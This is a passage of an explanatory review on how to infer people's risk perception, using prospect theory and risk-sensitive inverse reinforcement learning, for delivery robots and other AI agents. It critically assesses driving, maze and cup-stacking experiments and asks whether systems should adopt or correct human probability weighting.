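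Tung and colleagues ran each condition with five random seeds and measured regret on new scenes. Regret is the value of the action the user would choose minus the value of the one the learner would choose. Each learner had the lower regret when its assumptions matched the simulated user.

The test favoured the CPT learner, which already had the right formulas and only had to find the parameters. Low regret also doesn't prove that a learner found out what the user cares about. If regret is measured in the user's own CPT values, as the definition suggests, a learner with perfect reward weights but undistorted probabilities would still have some regret. The paper doesn't report how close the estimated reward weights were to the true ones.

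The profile based on Tversky and Kahneman also differs from their model because it uses their parameters, 0.61 and 0.69, in Prelec's curve. With a parameter of 0.69, that curve gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 5.7%, compared with 4.0% on Tversky and Kahneman's own curve. The researchers leave testing with people to future work.

### Demonstrations from drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from what someone does, the rewards or costs that would make those actions sensible. Most versions assume that people minimize their average cost. Majumdar and colleagues (2017) published a version that allows for other attitudes to risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends it and reports a test on ten people in a realistic driving simulator.

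They assume that a driver uses some coherent risk measure, without specifying which. A theorem says that every coherent measure is the worst average cost over some set of probability distributions:

risk(cost) = max over q in P of E_q[cost].

The set P is called the risk envelope. If it contains only the true distribution, the driver is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, she cares only about the worst case.

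Each action a person takes rules out part of the possible envelope. In the robot example, the envelope is a range of collision probabilities, and the highest one determines the score. A customer who takes the fast route shows that her highest probability is at most 1.5%, because above that the slow route would be better. With more choices, the estimated range shrinks but still contains the true one.

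This exact method applies to single decisions. For driving, Singh and colleagues instead searched jointly for the most likely envelope and cost weights. To keep the calculation manageable, they limited each driver to 15 possible trajectories over the next 1.5 seconds and 5 over the 1.5 seconds after that.

The participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car accelerated, braked or did nothing, each with a probability of 30%, or changed lanes, with a probability of 10%. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for a minute. The researchers then trained the model on one minute of driving and tested it on another.

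One driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. According to the model, this driver acted as if the probability of braking were between 50% and 85%, and its predictions of the distance between the cars were 22.0% more accurate than those of a risk-neutral model. The improvement was 13.3% for another driver, who seemed to give braking very little weight but was unsure about acceleration. A third followed at about three car lengths and showed no clear bias, so the two models did about equally well.

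On a separate minute of driving, the distance predictions improved for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22.0% and by about 10.6% on average. This is better evidence than a closer fit to the training data, which would be expected because the risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive one. Still, it comes from only ten people doing the same task again.

It is less clear what the envelope measures. The participants had to learn the probabilities while driving, so a high figure for braking could reflect a false belief, a high decision weight or both. About 12 of the roughly 40 manoeuvres in a minute, or 30%, are braking. Participants who counted them would soon notice that 50% was too high, but they were probably too busy trying not to crash to count.

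The estimated costs also depended on the choice of risk model. For the driver who gave braking little weight, the weight on falling far behind was 0.64 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 in the risk-neutral one. A designer using the risk-neutral model would have concluded that this driver cared much less about keeping up.

An envelope can't reproduce human risk either, because coherent measures are subadditive and human risk is not. But an envelope attaches weights to particular manoeuvres, so it need not be law-invariant. The driver who kept six car lengths away had a high weight for braking and a low one for accelerating, although both had the same 30% chance. An envelope can therefore represent someone who worries about one kind of event in particular, which a weighting curve can't do.

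### Methods tested on simulated agents

Two other inverse methods estimate parts of prospect theory directly, but only from the behaviour of simulated agents. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) infers an outcome-value function. The agent learns by trial and error and applies this function to the difference between each result and what it expected. The inverse method adjusts the function until the model's action probabilities match the observed behaviour. The method has no separate probability-weighting function, but it can reproduce probability weighting when only two events are possible.

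A test of the method used simulated passengers who had to decide whether to take a ride now or wait for a lower price. The prices and travel times came from Uber data for Washington, D.C. The method recovered the passengers' probabilities of taking the ride to within about 1 percentage point on average.

In a grid-world experiment, the agent had an S-shaped outcome-value function, but the learner assumed an exponential one. The learner's average error was more than three times as large as with the right kind of function, but it still predicted the agent's most likely path correctly. A model can therefore predict someone's usual behaviour even when it assumes a function of the wrong shape.

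The error fell slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs roughly halved it. Ratliff and Mazumdar used up to 10,000 runs, far more than most people would provide. Their theoretical guarantee is also weakest for situations the agent rarely visits. For a driver, these include near-collisions, which a designer would most want to know about.

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) studies two agents that have to leave a room through different doors without colliding, and each has to predict the other's moves. Some agents assume that the other agent will adapt to them, and some look one step further ahead. A CPT weighting curve distorts the probabilities that an agent assigns to the other's moves.

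The method used 100 pairs of simulated paths to estimate each agent's rewards, weighting parameter and depth of reasoning. It identified the depth correctly in 86% of cases for one agent and 92% for the other. Its estimated rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a standard method. But the standard method left out both CPT and limited reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from CPT.

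### Finding the reference point

In the certainty-equivalent example, the customer's answer of 9 minutes implied a decision weight of 15% if every minute counts equally. That calculation assumed that she regards any delay as a loss. If she instead expects the parcel to be 5 minutes late, the certain 9 minutes is a loss of 4 minutes, and the gamble offers a 90% chance of a gain of 5 and a 10% chance of a loss of 55.

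With a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 and a weight of 80% on the gain, her answer means that

−2.25 × 4 = 0.8 × 5 − w(0.1) × 2.25 × 55.

The weight w(0.1) is now about 10.5%. The same answer suggests clear overweighting with one reference point and almost none with the other.

Inverse methods often avoid the problem by setting the reference point to zero, but zero can mean different things. Ratliff and Mazumdar apply their curve to surprises, so zero is what the agent already expects. But when they discuss the taxi rides, they treat positive rewards as gains and negative rewards as losses. Tian and colleagues make every reward at least 1, which their proof of convergence requires. With a reference point of zero, even a collision counts as a small gain, so their method can't learn loss aversion. Tung and colleagues include a reference point in their CPT formula but don't state its value for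 the simulated users.

Researchers can estimate the reference point from people's choices. Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu did this in an experiment published in 2020, with payoffs of up to a week's salary. They fitted a model that allowed for several rules people might use to set the reference point. The most common rules were the status quo and a security level, which is the highest of the available options' worst outcomes. They found little support for reference points based on expectations.

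The worst return is 7 on the robot's slow route and −190 on its fast one, so the security level is 7, the higher of the two. The slow route then counts as neither a gain nor a loss. A person using this rule could have a different reference point for every pair of routes, which a fixed number can't represent.

A designer can also test whether the promised delivery time affects the reference point by promising some customers delivery in 10 minutes and others in 13, then asking both groups the same questions about delays. If their answers differ, it probably does, and the operator may be able to influence the reference point through the times shown in the app.

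### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Small probabilities matter most for safety, but they are the hardest to ask about. Suppose the customer is asked what certain delay would be as bad as a 1% chance of a 60-minute delay, and each minute counts equally. An answer of 1 minute implies a decision weight of 1.7%, 2 minutes implies 3.3%, and 3 minutes implies 5%. Rounding to whole minutes is therefore enough to hide the difference between mild and strong overweighting.

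Noise in her answers makes this worse. If they have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the operator would need about 60 independent answers to estimate the average to within half a minute with 95% confidence, and repeated answers wouldn't be independent because people remember their earlier ones. For a 50% chance of the same delay, a single answer gives the weight to within about 7 percentage points, which is often accurate enough. Longer delays would make the answers easier to tell apart, but the result would then depend more on the shape of the outcome-value function.

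The trade-off method is limited in a different way, because it needs many steps to measure the weights of small probabilities. With five equal steps in subjective loss, it can measure the probabilities that receive weights of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. On the polynomial curve, a weight of 20% corresponds to a probability of about 10%. The same curve gives a 1% chance a weight of 2.4%, which would take about 42 steps to measure. Errors in each step would also carry over into all the later ones.

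Comparisons can target a small probability more efficiently. If outcomes keep their face value, a customer who chooses the slow route, with its return of 7, must give the collision a weight above 1.5%. If the slow route took 15 minutes instead of 13, its return would be 5, and choosing it would imply a weight above 2.5%. The designer could set each new travel time to halve the remaining range, so four questions would narrow a range of 0% to 10% to about 0.6 percentage points.

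This assumes that the customer never makes a mistake. If each answer is right only four times in five, the designer could ask each question five times and accept the majority answer. That takes 20 questions, and there is still about a one in five chance that at least one majority answer is wrong. These questions also give the weight of only one probability for one customer.

Demonstrations provide the least information about very rare events. The rarest manoeuvre in Singh and colleagues' experiment had a probability of 10% and occurred about four times in the minute used for training. A manoeuvre with a probability of 1% would probably not have occurred.

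The same difficulty affects simulated distributions. If an action leads to a collision 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that none of Tung and colleagues' 50 runs contains a collision. If any of them does, the estimated probability of a collision is at least 2%.

### Showing a distribution to someone who can't inspect it

Tung and colleagues' simulated users could take in 50 runs of each action at once, but a person would have to watch them one at a time. If each run lasted 10 seconds, comparing two actions would take about 17 minutes, and the person would then have to remember how often each outcome occurred.

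The designer can instead describe the distribution, for example with a grid of 100 squares where one red square represents a collision. This makes the probability clear, but it turns the task into a choice from description, so the resulting curve may be wrong for customers who only watch the robot.

Another option is to show one ordinary run and one collision, captioned "99% of trips" and "1% of trips". The customer can then see what a collision looks like without watching hundreds of runs. But the collision is half of what she sees, which may make it seem more important than its 1% frequency suggests.

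A return distribution with many outcomes also has to be simplified before people can judge it. For example, a robot's trips may differ in length, comfort, distance from pedestrians and whether they end in a collision. The designer could show customers only the total return of each trip, but then they would have to know what 200 points are worth. Showing every feature separately may give them too many outcomes to compare.

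A language model has too many possible outputs to list. If one answer in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, a user would have to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an example. A designer can group the answers into categories such as helpful, useless and dangerous, and tell people how common each one is, but their choices then depend on how she drew the categories. Someone who accepts a 0.1% chance of a "dangerous" answer may have been imagining something much milder than what the model wrote.

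## How could one tell whether a fitted model of perception is right?

Suppose a customer would pay up to $11 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. She may give the 5% chance a decision weight of about 11%, as the polynomial curve (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) does. Or she may weight it at exactly 5% and feel the loss as if it were $220. Both explanations predict the same payment, so asking her again about the same gamble can't show which is right.

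Asking about a different probability can distinguish a customer who distorts probabilities from one who exaggerates losses. The polynomial curve leaves a 50% chance undistorted, so a customer with that curve would pay up to $50 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $100. A customer who feels the $100 loss as $220 would pay up to $110, which is absurd because it is more than she could lose. The same attitude makes sense for a collision, since nobody can look up how many minutes of delay an injury is worth.

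### What varying the probability leaves open

Even a long series of such questions may not be enough. Suppose the designer always asks which sure loss c is as bad as a chance p of losing x and otherwise nothing. If L is the subjective loss, the answer satisfies

L(c) = w(p) × L(x).

Raising both sides to a power k gives L(c)^k = w(p)^k × L(x)^k, so a person with the loss curve L^k and the weighting curve w^k would give the same answers for every p and x.

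If a customer counts losses at face value and has the polynomial curve, then with k at about 1.36 her answers also fit someone who weights a 5% chance at exactly 5% but minds large losses disproportionately. The two descriptions differ most where safety matters. A 1% chance has a weight of 2.4% in the first and 0.6% in the second.

Questions with two possible losses can distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose the customer faces an even chance of losing $100 or $50. The description that takes losses at face value predicts that she will find a sure loss of $75 equally bad, while the other predicts $71. But if her answers have a standard deviation of $10, the designer needs about 50 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

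The distinction may not matter for the delivery robot. The polynomial curve is almost straight near zero, multiplying a 0.1% chance by 2.40 and a 1% chance by 2.36. A designer who leaves the probabilities alone and makes a collision about 2.4 times as bad, relative to a normal trip, would get practically the same choices between routes with small risks. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses multiplies a 0.1% chance by 8.4 and a 1% chance by 4.0, so with that curve the two explanations lead to different choices even when the risks are small.

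### Can observation separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much of this problem remains when an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

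Their basic theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. If the customer always chooses the slow route, for example, all of these descriptions fit:

- She wants to avoid collisions and plans well.
- She wants nothing in particular and takes the slow route regardless.
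- She wants collisions and always does the opposite of what would cause them.

Choosing the simplest description would not rule out the last two, though most people would dismiss them as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. Describing a customer who wants nothing takes hardly more than a record of what she does. Describing one who wants collisions is about as simple as describing one who avoids them, because only two signs have to change. A realistic description is longer because it must also specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Choosing by simplicity therefore favours the description in which the customer wants nothing, and it can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

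The researchers proved the claims about empty and reversed descriptions for programming languages in which the necessary operations are short. They only conjecture that realistic descriptions are longer, and support this with evidence such as disagreement between cultures about which behaviour is rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone can't supply. Experiments with gambles rely on several:

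- People prefer more money to less.
- How much someone minds a loss doesn't depend on its probability, and the weight of a probability doesn't depend on what is at stake.
- People choose the option with the higher score more often than the other one.

With these assumptions and enough varied questions, researchers can estimate both curves. It is hard to dispute that people prefer more money to less, but no equally safe assumption determines the value they place on a collision. It is also doubtful that weights are separate from outcomes when the outcomes aren't money. For example, the cautious driver in Singh and colleagues' experiment gave braking far more weight than equally likely acceleration.

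Evidence about how someone reaches a decision may help test a fitted model. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have calculated that her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Both explanations fit her call, but knowing how she reasoned would distinguish them. A customer's explanation of why she chose the slow route would help in the same way, provided that the designer interprets it correctly.

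### Caution without distorted perception

A person's behaviour over time is even harder to interpret than a single choice, because an early loss can rule out later gains. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) calculated the best behaviour for an agent that maximizes its average discounted reward without distortion. The agent has resources, and its run ends in a catastrophe if they fall to zero. At each step it chooses between a fixed change and a gamble. Chen solved 495 versions of this problem.

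In one version, the safe action adds 1, while the gamble adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise subtracts 30. The gamble adds 5.1 on average, but the agent takes the safe action whenever a single loss would end its run. An observer who considered only the immediate rewards would have to explain this choice as a distortion. She could wrongly infer that the agent gives the 35% chance of a loss a weight above 43%, or that it counts losses at least 1.4 times as much as gains.

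The agent does the opposite when its position is getting worse. In another version, the safe action takes away 16, while the gamble adds 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise takes away 50, so it loses 18 on average. The agent gambles when the safe action would also lead to catastrophe. In all 69 declining versions, it gambled at the levels closest to the end. Like the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, it avoids risk when it expects gains and seeks risk when it expects losses.

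Chen also compared how much a loss and a win change the agent's expected future reward. In the growing version described above, when the agent is far from the catastrophe, a loss matters about 2.23 times as much as a win, close to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion factor of 2.25. But the match depends on the settings. When wins and losses are the same size, the ratio is 1.55 if the agent wins 55% of the time and 4.34 if it wins 80% of the time. Chen warns against treating the ratio as an estimate of the psychological factor.

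The resemblance to prospect theory is incomplete in other ways too. In the growing versions, the agent's value curve is S-shaped, with the upward-bending part near the catastrophe. Prospect theory predicts that people gamble in that part of the curve, but this agent is cautious there. The model also has no probability weighting, and Chen doesn't claim that it explains human behaviour.

Neither caution nor desperation over a whole run is good evidence of misperception. A customer who will lose her job if one more parcel is late may choose the most reliable route even if she judges every probability correctly. The designer can check this by offering her the same gamble when the result won't affect anything that follows. If she is then willing to gamble, her earlier caution probably came from the consequences of a late parcel.

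### Predicting new choices

A model with several parameters can usually fit the choices used to estimate them. A better test is to estimate the parameters from some of a person's choices and predict the rest, including choices for which competing models make different predictions.

What CPT's predictive success shows depends on the model it is compared with. If CPT predicts better than a model based on average reward, the person is probably not risk-neutral, but a curved outcome-value function could explain that without any probability weighting. To support probability weighting, CPT has to predict better than a model with curved outcome values and undistorted probabilities. It should also be compared with a simple rule such as "she will do what most people did", because a perceptual model that predicts no better than that rule adds nothing to the predictions.

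People's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. Suppose someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when a question is repeated, and her lapses are independent and equally common for all questions. She then gives her usual answer about 89% of the time, so no model can predict more than that in the long run, and a model that predicts 85% would be close to the limit.

### Retests and other methods

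A designer can estimate a customer's weighting curve once and keep using it only if the curve is stable. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects were not very consistent, with an average correlation of 0.55 between two sessions. However, a person's attitude may stay the same even when the estimates change, because the loss curve and weighting curve can change together and leave most predictions the same, as in the example with the power k. The designer should therefore compare the predictions from the two sessions as well as the parameters.

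Different ways of measuring risk preference should also agree. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* by giving 1,507 people six behavioural tasks. The results were inconsistent across tasks for absolute levels of risk-taking, the ranking of participants and the parameters of CPT. The inconsistency in CPT parameters is the most worrying for a designer, because the same person can appear to have a different weighting curve or loss-aversion factor in another task.

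Some disagreement comes from noise. If two methods each have a retest correlation of 0.55, their results will correlate at only about 0.55 even if they measure the same thing. Some people may also misunderstand a task. But the inconsistency that Pedroni and colleagues found persisted after they accounted for such factors, partly because participants used different decision strategies in different tasks. The researchers suggest that people may construct a risk preference when a task requires one, instead of having a fixed preference that every task reveals.

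If so, a customer may have no single correct curve. A model could still predict her choices in one kind of task, so the designer should measure her preferences in a format close to the one in which the robot will use them.

Questionnaires are an alternative to behavioural tasks. In a 2017 study, Renato Frey and colleagues found that people's reports of their own risk-taking were more stable over six months than their behaviour in tasks, and that different questionnaires agreed with each other better than different tasks did. But a designer can't work out from an answer like "I usually avoid risks" how much weight to give a 1% chance of a collision.

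### From gambles to the robot

A model estimated from gambles over money also has to predict people's choices in the task where the agent will use it. If a customer's answers about money imply that she weights a 1% chance as 2.4%, she should choose the robot's slow route, because any weight above 1.5% favours it. If she chooses the fast route, her weighting curve for money may not apply to collisions, or she may mind a collision less than the designers' −190 implies.

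The designer can separate these possibilities by asking the customer to make several choices between routes with different travel times and collision risks. She uses some of the choices to estimate how bad a collision is for this customer, then predicts the rest using that estimate and the weighting curve from the gambles. The risks have to cover a wide range, such as 1% to 50%. If they were all below 1%, assuming a distorted weight or a worse collision would lead to almost the same predictions, as explained above. No one would accept a robot with a 50% chance of hitting someone, so the high-risk questions would have to be hypothetical or involve a milder accident, such as a damaged parcel.

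Machine-learning researchers often skip this step. Prashanth and colleagues used Tversky and Kahneman's numbers for traffic delays, and *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* uses the same exponents for the cost of hitting obstacles in a grid. These values may be reasonable starting points, but neither paper checked them against people's choices in the new task.

### Agreement on reflection

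Even if a model passes all these tests, the designer can mislabel what it measures. If the model predicts that a customer will treat a 1% risk like a 2.4% risk, the extra weight may be a mistake that she would like to correct, or it may express how much she cares about avoiding accidents. The designer can't tell which from her choices, so they have to ask her.

The designer can first show the customer the robot's logs, to rule out a false belief as the reason for the customer's choice. If the choice stays the same, the designer can explain that it implies a weight of 2.4% and ask whether the customer wants the robot to use that weight. The designer should also explain what else could justify the same choice, such as a higher penalty for collisions, because a customer who wants a careful robot may not care which number makes it careful.

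The answer may depend on how the designer asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais choices. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that changing the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. They conclude that a person's judgement of her own rationality isn't a fixed fact that an algorithm can look up.

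The designer can at least measure the problem by varying the order of the arguments between customers. If the order has little effect, their considered answers are probably informative. If it determines the answer for many of them, their agreement reflects the presentation more than their values.

### Agents described as human-like

Some researchers call agents human-like because the agents maximize a formula derived from human choices. This describes how the agents were designed, but checking whether they act as people would in the same situation requires data from people.

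According to *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, its CPT agents behave more like "a human user who might be placed in the same environment" than an ordinary agent does. The researchers tested the agents in two simulated grids with obstacles. They did not test any people in these grids, but assumed that a person would take a longer route to avoid the obstacles.

The comparison has other problems. In the larger grid, an ordinary square costs 1 and the lowest-cost obstacle costs 10. The ordinary agent, meant to minimize expected discounted cost, hit that obstacle almost 30 times per run, while the better CPT agent hit it about once in a hundred runs. Thirty visits add about 270 to the undiscounted cost, so an agent that had learned to minimize expected cost should have avoided them too. The CPT agents also trained differently, trying an action several times and continuing from the lowest-cost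 state they had reached. The large gap between the agents is therefore probably due more to training than to human-like perception. Loss aversion can't have contributed, because the formula used the same curve for gains and losses, without multiplying losses by 2.25.

In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) set out to give agents "human-like risk sensitivity" and tested them in a more realistic simulation of a robot crossing a crowd. They first trained a neural network to maximize average reward. They then reset its last layer and trained that layer separately for average reward, for CPT value and for CVaR over the worst 25% of runs. The table shows results from 5,000 test runs with 10 simulated pedestrians.

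| Measure maximized in the second stage | Average reward | Reward at the worst 1% mark | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| CPT value | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |

The CPT agent was slower and reached the goal more often. It also achieved a higher average reward than the agent trained to maximize average reward. This can't happen if that agent has found the best policy for its objective, so part of CPT's advantage may come from easier or more successful training. In more crowded tests, with 11 to 15 pedestrians, the CPT agent again reached the goal more often, but its reward at the worst 1% mark was lower than the average-reward agent's (−0.123 against −0.066).

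The reference point in this experiment didn't come from people either. Markowitz and colleagues sensibly made it depend on how far the robot got, so that the robot would not gain by colliding early to save time. They acknowledge that imitating people may be only a step towards better ways of handling risk. The experiment gives a reason to try CPT as a training objective, but it doesn't show how closely the robot resembles a person.

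Newer papers have the same limitation. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, study games between AI agents and simulated humans, which are programs that follow prospect theory. The results show what would happen if people followed the theory, and Waldner and colleagues write that they don't aim to predict how people and AI systems will behave. The users in the 2026 experiment by Tung and colleagues were also programs.

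Recent experiments with human participants, such as those by Oprea and by Bernheim and colleagues, test theories of choice rather than agents built from them. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted a perceptual model to individual people and then tested an agent based on that model with the same people.

### Robots that predict risk-aware partners

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) reports an older set of experiments that did include people. The researchers wanted robots to predict their human partners better. Their robot uses CPT to predict what a person will do and then plans its own actions around that prediction, so it doesn't need to perceive risk as a person does. The researchers compared CPT with a "noisily rational" model, in which people usually choose the action with the highest average reward but sometimes make random errors.

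| Experiment | Participants | Choice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 online | Stop at a yellow light or accelerate | Fit to the choices |
| Cup stacking, online | 50 | Stable or unstable tower | Fit to the choices |
| Cup stacking, laboratory | 10 | Same, with a real robot | Time, robot's path and ratings |
| Maze | 17 | Routes with uncertain rewards | Prediction of a second maze |

In the driving experiment, participants imagined returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating had the better average result, but most participants stopped. The noisily rational model can't explain this, because at best it predicts that people choose at random.

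The CPT model fitted much better, and Kwon and colleagues interpret its parameters to mean that the drivers overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But the choices would also make sense if the drivers judged both correctly and didn't want to run a red light. Many people would avoid it even if someone else paid the ticket, because it is illegal and could hurt someone. This is the same problem as with the customer and her $11, in a setting where the researchers had assumed they knew the value of every outcome.

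The good fit is also weak evidence because the CPT model can fit either caution or recklessness. It has six adjustable parameters, while the noisily rational model has one. In a follow-up simulation, the CPT model also fitted drivers who recklessly accelerated when the light would almost certainly turn red. Kwon and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, and it is one for a robot that has to deal with both kinds of driver.

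The cup-stacking task had explicit rewards. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most people chose the stable tower. The averages are so close that even slight risk aversion would explain that choice.

Tversky and Kahneman's published parameters predict the opposite choice. They give the 20% chance of success a weight of about 26%, which makes the unstable tower worth as much as a sure 23 points. The fitted model must therefore have used other parameter values. The values may differ because participants learned the odds from experience, which often lowers the weight people give to rare outcomes. The online group watched five videos of each tower, and the unstable tower stayed up in only one of them.

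For the online group, Kwon and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the models, but the test's degrees of freedom match the 30 sets of parameters drawn by their fitting program, not the 50 participants. Drawing more sets would have made the result look more certain without adding any information about people.

In the laboratory, each participant built towers with a robot arm that tried to pick up a cup the person didn't want. Participants chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted that they would choose the unstable tower and often reached for the same cup as its partner. With the CPT model, the pairs finished significantly faster and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also rated the robot as more efficient, but most other ratings did not differ significantly. These results are evidence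 that better predictions help people. However, a robot that counted earlier choices would also have predicted the stable tower and gained the same advantage.

The maze experiment is the best test of the model itself. Each player saw two versions of a maze with the same walls but different rewards, and knew they had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. The researchers fitted both models to each player's route through one maze, then used them to predict the player's route through another. CPT predicted the new routes better on average (p < 0.05). Extra parameters alone don't guarantee better predictions of new routes.

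The players' choices also had the pattern that probability weighting predicts. Of the 17 players, 12 gave up a sure reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. And 15 chose an option that averaged about 0.9 over one that averaged more than 1 but had a 5% chance of losing 10. They seem to have overweighted the 5% chance both of winning 25 and of losing 10.

Other explanations are possible. A model with undistorted probabilities could produce the same choices if its outcome values rose steeply for large gains and fell steeply for losses, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test such a model. The players also had only two minutes per maze, which made it very hard to calculate the best route, so they may have relied on a rule of thumb, such as going for the biggest prize and avoiding the biggest penalty. Repeating the experiment without the time limit, and with the 5% chance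 changed to 1%, 20% and 50%, would help to distinguish such a rule from a weighting curve.

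## Should a system adopt people's misperceptions or correct for them?

Suppose a customer of the delivery robot knows that the fast route has a 1% risk of a collision and agrees that a collision is worth −190, but still gives the collision a weight of 2.4%. She therefore prefers the slow route, although the fast one has the higher average return. The designer knows how the customer ranks the routes and why, but must still decide which one the robot should take.

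### The case for adopting people's rankings

The case for the slow route is that the customer has to live with the result, so a robot acting for her should take the risks she would take. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) call this the deferential view, a term from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Their paper, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, is about AI systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. They wrote it for the research group Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI.

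One argument for adopting people's misperceptions is that correcting for them is paternalistic. A robot that takes the fast route for the customer's own good, without her consent, interferes with her freedom to decide how to pursue her own goals, even if that route works out better on average.

A person may also care about the risk itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who puts a cautious client's retirement savings into an extremely risky bet and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If her caution was only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing. But if she dislikes having her savings at risk, the adviser has taken away something she valued, even though the bet paid off.

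Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz argue that an agent trained on people's preferences isn't truly aligned with its user unless it follows her attitude to risk. Lepel and Barakat put this into practice by making the CPT value the agent's objective.

The argument for deference is much weaker when the customer has a false belief, because she would presumably want the robot to ignore it. Deferring to a person also differs from maximizing a formula fitted to her choices. With the polynomial curve, the robot scores best by occasionally taking the fast route. A customer who asked for the slow route hasn't agreed to that, so a deferential robot should follow her request rather than the formula.

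### The case for correcting them

Decision analysts help people such as doctors and patients make difficult choices. They usually ask a person about simple gambles, calculate her utilities from the answers and recommend the option with the highest expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) pointed out in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* that this calculation assumes people follow expected utility when they answer. Because they don't, the calculated utilities are wrong, and different ways of asking give systematically different results.

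They propose using prospect theory to infer the utilities behind a person's answers, then using expected utility to make the recommendation. The method is meant for cases where the analyst can't go back to the person and discuss the inconsistencies with her. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between two standard methods of measuring utility.

A medical example shows how much the correction can matter. Suppose a patient with back pain would accept at most a 10% risk of immediate death in exchange for a cure. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, expected utility implies that life with back pain has a utility of 0.9. Prospect theory treats her present health, with utility U, as the reference point. A cure is then a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U, so her answer means that

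w⁺(0.9) × (1 − U) = 2.25 × w⁻(0.1) × U.

With Tversky and Kahneman's curves, w⁺(0.9) is 0.71 and w⁻(0.1) is 0.17, which makes U about 0.65. The uncorrected figure therefore greatly understates her pain. She refused higher risks because of loss aversion and the extra weight she gave to a small chance of death.

But if the analyst bases his recommendation on expected utility, he will tell her to accept a risk of death of up to 35%, although she said her limit was 10%. Anyone who thinks the distortions are errors has to accept this conclusion. If it seems absurd, that is a reason to doubt either the parameters or the idea that her caution was a mistake.

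Correcting for the distortion also makes the robot in the earlier example less careful. An analyst who overlooks the customer's weight of 2.4% infers that she values a collision at −460, and the robot stays on the slow route. If he corrects for the weight, he gets −190, and the robot takes the fast route through the crowded square.

There is still a good argument for the correction, because the fast route's average return is one point higher, which adds up over many trips. If the extra weight comes from the difficulty of the arithmetic, as some of the experiments on noise and complexity suggest, the customer may be glad to let a machine do it. But if the analyst has misread her and she really does value a collision at −460, the correction removes something she cares about.

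Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, review attempts to apply such corrections in health economics, where analysts measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts for less. One study valued a year with moderate trouble walking and slight pain at 0.706 using the gamble with death, and at 0.605 by asking how many years of life people would give up for full health. Lipman and colleagues then imagine a treatment that restores full health for 30 years at €20,000 a year.

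| | Cost per quality-adjusted life year, gamble with death | Cost per quality-adjusted life year, giving up years |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | €68,027 | €50,632 |
| Corrected | €36,765 | €35,842 |

After the correction, the two methods almost agree and the treatment looks like much better value. However, Lipman and colleagues warn that the agreement may be an artefact, because the corrected weights seemed quite low and bunched together. If a correction pushes every answer towards the middle of the scale, the methods will agree whether or not they have become more accurate. Many studies also apply average parameters to everyone, although people differ widely. Bleichrodt and colleagues, for example, fixed the weighting parameter at 0.61 in one analysis. By 2019, no country had adopted the approach in its guidelines for economic evaluations.

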